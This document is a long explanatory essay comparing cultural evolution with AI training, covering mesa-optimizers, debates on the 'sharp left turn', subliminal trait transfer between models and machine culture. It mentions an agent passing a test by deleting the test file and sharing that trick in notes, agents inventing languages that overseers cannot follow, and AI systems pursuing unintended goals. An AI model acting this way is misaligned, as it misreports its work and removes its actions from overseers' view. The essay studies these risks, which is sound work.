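Optimization roughly means finding, among many possibilities, one that scores well by some criterion. According to *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel they can recognize it, but nobody has found it easy to define exactly.

The essay *Selection vs Control* argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. Selection means producing many variants, scoring them and keeping the best. A village that tries 100 bread recipes over a century and keeps the ones people like is using selection. Control means steering a single course of events toward a goal, as a heat-seeking missile does. A cook with one pot of soup is using control when she tastes it, adds salt and tastes again, and she can't start over if she adds too much.

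Natural selection is selection repeated many times without planning ahead. A person has only one life to steer, but she can select in her imagination by comparing several careers before she begins one. Chess programs also combine steering and selection, since they play a single game but examine many possible moves at each turn.

Culture mostly works by selection, because a norm can spread without anyone planning it. But it isn't a pure case of selection, because norms change each other's value, unlike the options in an ordinary search. For example, once most parents pay for private tutoring, a norm of having four children becomes harder to follow.

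### Natural selection and the human mind

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

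In machine learning, a training algorithm searches for a neural network that does well at a task. The network it finds may itself work by searching, for instance by comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm a base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The two can have different objectives. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that looks for red things will do as well as one that looks for doors. If the doors are later blue, it will ignore them and go to any red object it finds.

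Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the distinction by treating natural selection as a base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers. Plants carry out responses that natural selection has already tested, whereas people can compare plans that none of their ancestors considered. Few people care how common their genes become, so their plans can lower their genetic fitness. The paper's example is deciding not to have children.

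This restates the mismatch explanation, with status in place of the color red. Status used to bring children. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One difficulty is that natural selection doesn't represent fitness internally, so it isn't strictly an optimizer by their definition.

Culture fits the scheme less well than the brain does. A mesa-optimizer is a single solution that a base optimizer has found, whereas many brains produce culture together by learning from one another. Culture also affects what those brains search for. For example, a girl may learn from her teacher to want a profession. Culture therefore has no obvious place above or below the mind in a hierarchy of optimizers.

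### Two optimizers or three?

Some people call culture the second optimizer, after genetic evolution. Others call it the third because they also count learning within a lifetime. Counting three matches formal models of cultural evolution, which, according to Chudek and colleagues, start from people who acquire behavior through genetically encoded responses, by learning alone, or by learning from others.

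| Process | What it changes | How fast | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | How common genes are | Usually many generations | Inclusive fitness |
| Individual learning | One person's habits and skills | Seconds to years | Whatever that person finds rewarding |
| Cultural evolution | How common norms and skills are | Weeks to centuries | Whatever people notice, remember, copy and teach |

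Counting individual learning separately from genes and culture helps explain some losses of fitness. A man who lived alone beside a large supply of honey might ruin his health by eating it, though nobody had taught him to. If genes and culture were the only processes counted, his behavior might be blamed on culture because natural selection wouldn't favor it. Culture adds copying, without which whatever he learned about honey would be lost at his death.

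*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a slow outer process and a fast inner one. The outer process has an indisputable criterion, such as death, bankruptcy or failure to reproduce, and it limits the inner process, whose criterion may be misguided. Natural selection would be the slow process that limits both individual learning and culture. This limit can be loose, however, because a group like the Amish would need two centuries to become half of a population, and norms about family life could change several times in that period.

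### Can culture improve things that nobody understands?

A search process needs variants to choose from, a way to keep the good ones, and a criterion that stays the same long enough to have an effect. To produce anything complicated, it also needs improvements that build on one another.

Chudek and colleagues give the example of a young hunter who looks at the arrows of the three most successful hunters he knows and makes his own arrows the average of their lengths. Suppose that six hunters use arrows of 60, 66, 72, 78, 84 and 90 centimeters, and that 80 is best. If success depends only on length, the top three use 72, 78 and 84, so the young hunter chooses 78. That is closer to the best length than the average of all six, which is 75, and he gets there without knowing any aerodynamics. Mistakes in copying keep producing new lengths for later hunters to choose from.

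Variation and retention are easy to find in real cultures, but it is harder to show that improvements built up because people copied selectively rather than because someone worked out what to do.

The best-known example is manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. In a chapter reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fiber. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fiber for two more days before baking them. This takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but people who ate boiled manioc for years could still develop goiter or paralysis. A woman who shortened the process would therefore notice no harm for a long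 time. Henrich concludes that people kept the full process because they trusted tradition over their own judgment.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* complains that Henrich does little to demystify the phrase "cultural evolution". With manioc, the mystery is what criterion people used to choose the processing steps. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that the hard early steps have the obvious benefits of removing bitterness and preventing sickness. The final step is only waiting. When they asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, whether waiting affects the taste, she said it gives the bread a sourdough flavor and a texture that people prefer.

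If people judged the bread by taste, they got safer bread because the same waiting improved both taste and safety. Taste would be a stand-in for safety, much as red was for doors, and a shortcut that produced the flavor but left the poison might spread just as easily. Mercier and Morin accept that Tukanoans may have learned to like the flavor because they grew up with it. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures, which would at least show whether the preference is widespread.

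Henrich's chapter also describes a study of 4,578 traditional recipes by Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman. People in hotter countries, where meat spoils faster, used more spices and more of those that kill bacteria best. Billing and Sherman suspect that people copied the cooking of healthier families, though the recipes don't show whom people copied. If they are right, the taste for hot spices may often have raised fitness, even though Richerson and Boyd used it to show the limits of genetic steering.

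### The wheel experiment and its critics

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to observe this kind of improvement directly. They used a wheel that rolls down a one-meter track at a speed that depends on where four weights sit on its spokes. French students had five tries each to make it faster, and passed their last two designs and the speeds to the next student in a chain of five. On their final try, the first students in the chains averaged 124 meters per hour and the fifth students 146, out of a maximum of about 154. Yet the fifth students were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would be faster, with both groups getting between four and five answers right out of ten.

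In other chains, students also passed on written theories, but this didn't make the wheels improve faster. Students who inherited a theory about one feature of the wheel mostly tried designs that fitted it, and learned less about the other feature that mattered.

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a flaw in the prediction test. Students could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels. This answer was never correct, but some students may have assumed it must sometimes be. A group in Lyon rebuilt the wheel, removed that option, and found that understanding improved along with speed.

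In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran another version with 90 people in Gothenburg, and the wheels again became faster. The speed of the wheels people built was related to the quality of their written theories, but not to their scores on the prediction test. The theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured how well people compare finished wheels, whereas the task had trained them to build wheels.

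Researchers also disagree about how people improve what they copy. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, challenge the view that people copy blindly and keep the versions that work. If people who reason about a tool tend to change it in the same useful direction, much of the search for better versions takes place in their heads. Morin makes a related point in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noting that the students weren't tinkering at random, because they avoided moving the weights in ways that reduced both acceleration and speed.

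These criticisms make it hard to claim that the students understood nothing, but a group can still improve a tool beyond what its members can explain. *Is causal inference the secret of our success?*, a commentary on a study of Hadza bow-makers in East Africa, also concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete understanding. But improvement isn't automatic. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that children's improvements did not accumulate in a building task.

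The wheel experiment can't show that culture has a target of its own, because the researchers supplied the target. They told the students to make the wheel faster and displayed its speed after every try, whereas parents get no score for their family norms.

### What could the target be?

One candidate for culture's target is ease of learning. In some experiments, a person tries to memorize invented names for pictures, and the next person learns whatever the first one reproduced. Names that people forget drop out, so those that last should be easy to learn even if they are no more useful. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that culture accumulates because of transmission itself, without special human intelligence. But ease of learning can't be the only criterion, because the Tukanoans use a long recipe when a shorter one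 would be easier to learn. It also explains little about family size, since "stop at two" and "have as many as come" are equally simple.

Prestige, the growth of institutions and the success of groups could all affect family size, but each can favor large or small families.

| Criterion | Favors large families when | Favors small families when |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Respected people have many children | Respected people have few |
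| Growth of an institution | It recruits its members' own children | It recruits other people's children |
| Success of a group | The group needs soldiers or farmhands | The group competes in skilled industries |

These criteria can also conflict in the same town, where the most respected people may have one child while the fastest-growing church expects six.

Saying that culture's target is simply to spread, or cultural fitness, is nearly as empty as saying that a bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap. The bottle cap example comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who use the term "behavioral objective" for whatever a system's behavior appears to optimize, so that even a bottle cap has one. Defining culture's target as whatever spreads is also close to the tautology that Dennett recognized in memetics.

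Genetic fitness also concerns what spreads, but it is a less empty target because most of a woman's genes share a route to the next generation. The things she has learned spread by different routes. Her religion may spread mainly through her children and her professional ambitions mainly through her pupils. In that case, selection on her religion favors having more children, while selection on her ambitions favors having fewer. This conflict is the strongest reason to doubt that culture as a whole has a single target.

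*The ground of optimization* offers a different test. It counts a system as optimizing if it moves predictably toward a small set of outcomes from a wide range of starting points, even if disturbed on the way. The system doesn't need a separate agent or a represented goal. European birth rates partly fit, since regions that started with very different rates ended up with similarly small families. But if two children were the target, fertility should also rise again after falling well below two, and Geruso and Spears found no such rebound.

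### Three descriptions of a small-family norm

Suppose that families in a town shrink from six children to two over a century. One possible explanation is that culture has a target other than genetic fitness, such as influence over other people, and that small families spread because they help people gain influence. To support this, researchers would have to show that the same target also predicts which norms spread in religion, work and diet, and that it still does so when circumstances change. For example, if television presenters replaced teachers as the people the young listen to, norms that help people become presenters should start to spread, whatever their effect on family size.

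Alternatively, people's own goals may diverge from genetic fitness, and culture may supply the means to reach them. The townspeople want comfort, status and a few well-educated children, and they learn from others about contraception and how small families live. Hubinger and colleagues' example of deciding not to have children fits this description, as does Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, in which couples have fewer children once an old stigma weakens. This explanation would gain support if people took up the small-family norm when it served something they already wanted and dropped it when it no longer did. Evidence against it would include people who limited their families for a career but kept to the norm after that career became impossible. But people also learn some of their goals from others, so researchers would need to find out whether the townspeople wanted status and comfort in the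 same way before the norm arrived.

Several selection processes may also interact without any of them having two children as a target. Teachers, relatives, churches and differences in fertility all affect the norm, and family size settles where their effects balance. In the earlier model of teachers and parents, the norm settled at 80% of adults. That share isn't a target, because it changes whenever young people give teachers more or less weight.

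This description fits the evidence best so far, because different influences seem to have mattered in different places, such as television in Brazil and, in Italy, migrants' contact with France. It is compatible with the previous description, since people's own goals can be among the influences. But it is also the easiest to fit to the facts, because a long enough list of processes can explain almost any birth rate afterward. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict a reversal, such as small-family norms weakening where parents begin to teach their children at home.

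## What does human culture suggest about AI training?

Natural selection produced people who could learn from one another, and some of what they learned then spread although it left them with fewer descendants. Some writers on AI safety take this as a warning, because AI developers also use a search process to produce systems that can learn. The inference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection produced brains that learn during a lifetime.
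2. Learning between people, a much faster process, led some of them to behave in ways that lower genetic fitness.
3. Natural selection could not correct this behavior before it became common.
4. AI training may also contain a faster process that the trainers do not steer.
5. AI systems may therefore come to pursue goals that their trainers did not intend, before anyone can correct them.

The first premise is safe to accept. The second is true of some behavior, though mismatch may instead explain much of the fall in fertility. The third describes the last two centuries fairly well, though selection may still catch up. The fourth matters most for AI, but human history can't establish it because it concerns how developers train models.

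We could also draw separate lessons from the human example about capability and about goals. Hunters improved the kayak but still wanted the same food, and a monastery can teach boys to want a celibate life without improving any tools. The "sharp left turn" scenario involves both capability and goals. AI systems suddenly become much more capable at many tasks, and the methods that had kept their goals acceptable stop working. Evidence for a sudden gain in capability isn't by itself evidence that goals will change.

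### Pope's argument about lost learning

In a 2023 essay that won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, Quintin Pope argued that human capability grew because humans began to pass on part of what they had learned, which let knowledge build up. Most other animals learn a great deal but lose nearly all of it when they die. Their genes record none of it, so each generation starts again.

Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. Natural selection adjusts the genes once in that time. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what brains learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. These numbers are guesses, and one adjustment in a brain may carry less useful information than one change in the genes. But the ratio is so large that his point would hold even if it were off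 by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Pope thinks AI training has no comparable loss of learning to eliminate. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which means measuring its error on a batch of examples and then slightly changing its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. The weights keep what the model learns. Developers usually start each new model from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last one. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their learning perfectly would not produce a leap like the human one.

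Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expects both routes to allow experiments along the way, but considers the second riskier because a model that keeps choosing its own data could gradually move away from human values.

### Kulveit's reply

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that other animals also pass on what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers grow up behind dams that earlier beavers built. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing, which would be useful for imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable, and brains already had the means, it is odd that only humans did it.

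Kulveit suggests that culture mattered because it was a new evolutionary process. Once an idea produced more than one copy of itself on average, ideas could spread through many brains, compete and outlive the people who held them. He imagines a world where reciting a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. In that world, our ancestors could have had plenty of capacity to pass on learning for a million years but gained little from it until someone stumbled on the string. Symbolic language might have been a discovery of this kind.

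Pope answered that other animals already pass on as much learning as their methods allow. These methods give each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture keeps growing. Kulveit doubts that animals have reached this limit and thinks they didn't pass on more because it wasn't worth the effort. Neither has the measurements to settle this.

If Kulveit is right, efficient training doesn't rule out a sudden gain, because AI systems could also stumble on a much better way of working together. But he concludes only that we don't understand the human case well enough to take a firm lesson from it. This counts against Pope more than against his opponents, since Pope's argument depends on knowing what caused the human leap. It also gives little support to anyone who uses that leap to predict one in AI.

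### Does the human case count as evidence at all?

Pope argued that to repeat the human leap for the same reasons, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learning process whose objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He thought no sane developer would do this.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that trouble doesn't require any of these conditions in full. The inner process can cause trouble whether or not anyone creates it deliberately. It only has to be better at the relevant tasks, not billions of times stronger, and supervision can exist but be too weak. For example, genetic fitness limits culture, but not enough to keep birth rates up. Mowshowitz adds that fitness limited culture more effectively when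 culture changed slowly.

Pope responded that his list described only a repeat of the human mechanism, not every way AI could go wrong. So on this point they were partly arguing about different claims. Their main disagreement is about what we can infer from a single case.

Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to the hypothesis that fast learning processes generally escape the slower process that produced them. If this hypothesis made human history certain, and human history had only a 10% chance of happening otherwise, then observing it should raise the probability to 81%. Pope thinks human history would have gone the same way even if the hypothesis were false, because of the lost learning. In that case the probability stays at 30%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should end up at 46%. (The starting probability is invented.)

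Mowshowitz argues that if people had turned out to care mainly about their genetic fitness, and civilization had developed slowly over millions of years, we would surely find that reassuring about AI. He concludes that the opposite finding should worry us at least a little. Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible, given how he understands learning. Because the causes of the human leap are so uncertain, a little more worry seems more reasonable than none.

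### What the human case says about goals

The argument about lost learning doesn't address goals, but Pope makes a separate argument that does. Pope argues that evolution didn't train today's adults, and so disputes the claim that it trained humans in one environment and their behavior went wrong in another. Each person learns from birth in her own surroundings. In this view, an ancient hunter and a modern teacher are more like two models trained on different data than one model used in two places.

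Mowshowitz doesn't find this comforting. If people's goals depend heavily on what they learn and how, the goals of AI systems may too, and developers keep changing both the data and the methods. I think the two sides disagree less on this than they seem to. The evidence from Brazilian serials and French migrants also suggests that people's aims depend partly on who provides the examples. The comparison with culture is therefore most useful as a reason to ask who or what chooses the examples a model learns from.

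### How gradient training differs from natural selection

| | Genes and human culture | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Natural selection acts over a lifetime | The weights change after each batch of examples |
| Oversight | Nobody supervises natural selection | Developers can test a model, retrain it or withdraw it |
| Choice of data | Parents, teachers and peers all choose what a child hears | Developers choose most of what a model sees |
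| Persistence | Genes don't record what a person learns, but other people may | Weights keep what a model learns in training, but usually not what it learns in a conversation |

Developers can correct an AI model much faster than natural selection can act on a cultural norm. A woman can adopt a small-family norm at 20, teach it for 40 years and die before selection has had any effect on it. A developer who notices an unwanted habit in a model can train against it the same week. But this works only for habits the developer notices, and some may be as hard to notice as a norm's effect on the number of grandchildren.

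Control over the data may be the most important difference between human culture and AI training in how learners acquire goals. In the earlier model of teachers and parents, the small-family norm could spread because parents didn't control whom their children listened to. A developer has more control than any parent, but nobody can read all the text that goes into a large model.

Three changes in how developers build AI systems could reduce these differences.

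The first is reinforcement learning on long reasoning. A model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a score, and training then makes whatever led to a high score more likely. If the score shows only whether the answer was right, the model gets at most one bit of information about 20,000 words of reasoning. This is closer to natural selection, which also provides one crude signal about a long series of decisions. But training still adjusts the probability of each word in the reasoning, while genes can't record a person's thoughts. The model's initial weights also contain a great deal about human values, and developers can read the reasoning as long as it stays in ordinary language. Long reasoning therefore only slightly reduces the difference in feedback between AI training and natural selection.

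Persistent memory weakens it more. Kulveit pointed out that GPT-4 forgot whatever a user had explained as soon as the user opened a new conversation. An agent that saves notes can keep what it learned, and other agents may read the notes. Suppose one agent finds it can pass a test by deleting the test file, and writes this down. If other agents copy the trick, it can spread without any change to the weights, so gradient training has no chance to correct it at the time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had shared information with one another on a large scale. This sharing makes such transmission possible, but it doesn't show that the agents' goals changed.

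Training on the outputs of other models is the kind of AI training that most resembles culture. A developer may have a model write many answers, keep the ones that a grader scores highly, and train the next model on those. In chess the rules identify the winner, so the grader can't be wrong. Pope notes that most real problems have no such grader, and that high scores eventually stop indicating high quality. Flavor may have been a proxy for safety in the Tukanoans' bread, and a grader could similarly keep rewarding a proxy for quality that no longer tracks it.

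### Traits that pass between models through data

Models can also pass on traits that no grader is looking for. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They trained a "student", a copy of the same underlying model, on those numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training. Teachers that had acquired broadly harmful behavior also passed it on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

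Gisler and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase ordinary sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software. A second model checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded any that changed the meaning. The remaining sentences contained almost no praise of dolphins, but student models trained on them chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles, under 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students still chose dolphins 18 points more often.

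These experiments show that one model can pass a trait to another, but a trait must also survive repeated copying to evolve. The untrained model already chose dolphins 32% of the time. If the teacher always chose them, it was 68 points above that level, and the student gained 19 points, about 28% of the difference. If every later student kept the same share of its teacher's preference, the preference would fall to about 5 points above the untrained level in the next generation and 1.5 in the one after. This assumes that each generation loses the same share, which nobody has established. But a trait that fades like this will disappear unless something favors the models that have it.

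The effect may also depend on the method of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a shortcut in which developers train a small addition to a model's weights and leave the weights themselves unchanged. In open-weight models, preferences passed to students when this addition was moderately complex, but not when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% when the instructions matched those used in training and in 13% when there were no instructions.

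On this evidence, subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on goals. But Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's service for training customers' models, and Nief and colleagues couldn't examine how that service works. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, and calls it a general phenomenon. Those experiments varied the task, while Nief and colleagues varied the training method, so the results are compatible.

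The source of the training data also matters, because subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) does cite evidence of transfer between different models when the questions cover a wide range of subjects, but human ideas pass between unrelated people much more easily. If hidden traits mostly stay within one family of models, a developer can do much to control them by testing the teacher before using its data. Natural selection has no equivalent way to screen what children are taught. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also describes a method that identified and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

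### Do AI agents have cultural evolution?

*Technohybridism* (2026) borrows the term "machine culture" from earlier work to mean that machines produce, pass on and select cultural variants. Researchers have observed parts of this among language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which pairs or small groups of agents developed shared conventions through conversation, without anyone imposing them. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents developed languages that looked inscrutable but that new agents could learn. Inventing such a language required a strong model, but weaker models could learn it. This is good evidence of transmission, and it matters for oversight because people may be unable to follow what the agents tell each other.

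Some experiments add selection. In a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a game in which they could give resources to each other. The better-scoring half survived each round, and new agents received the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that selection may not have caused these changes. A model might tend to write more generous strategies each time, regardless of which agents survived, much as people who redraw a crooked star tend to straighten it. For this reason, its experiment includes a comparison without selection.

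In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms, vote on them and keep the winners. The paper notes that the result depends partly on the underlying model's biases. If those biases are strong, developers have more influence over machine culture than parents have over human culture, because developers can change the biases through training.

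People can also select which agents spread. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users choose a model and give it a general direction, and less successful users copy more successful ones. Agents spread if they help their users do well against others, which could conflict with what developers want. But these simulations measure what agents do in a game. An agent that gives away less after reading a predecessor's advice has changed its strategy, but it may have no lasting goal that could change.

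### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Ideologies have led people to murder and suicide, but societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI systems take over most of the work, including making art and providing companionship, that limit could disappear even if no AI system seized power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes the worry about culture, which is that a flood of AI-generated material would change how culture evolves and might exploit people's weaknesses.

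Kulveit (2026), in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, argues that nobody today believes the prophecy behind the Xhosa cattle-killing because it destroyed the community that believed it. A disease that kills its victims too quickly can't spread far, unless it lives mainly in another species. Ideas have likewise always needed living people, but an idea that spreads mainly among AI systems wouldn't need them.

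The celibate Shakers would illustrate the limit better than the Xhosa do. Many Xhosa who believed the prophecy survived, and its failure was reason enough for them to abandon it. One commenter also pointed out that there are more than nine million Xhosa today.

The general argument doesn't depend on the Xhosa. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each holder of a harmless belief passes it to 1.5 other people. A version that kills more than a third of its holders before they pass it on dies out. But if AI systems also pass that version to each other, and each copy produces 1.2 more, it keeps spreading however many people it kills. It would spread just as well if it killed nobody, though, and another commenter raised this objection, asking why such ideas should be hostile to people rather than indifferent.

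Kulveit answers that the more likely danger is ideas that lead people to spend their resources on spreading those ideas through AI. Selection would then favor the harm, because the money or attention that people give up makes the idea spread. His example is the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and should receive its wealth. Voting wouldn't protect people who had come to want this. A critic replied that people already waste their resources in many ways, and that being persuaded by an AI system to give them up would be one more.

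The essay supports its argument with one small case. In 2024 Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article for the recipe. The recipe passed from AI to a person and back again, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's goals, and every stage needed people. AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and customers, so an idea that ruined its human audience would soon stop spreading among AI systems too. The limit Kulveit describes would disappear only if AI systems could keep themselves running without us.
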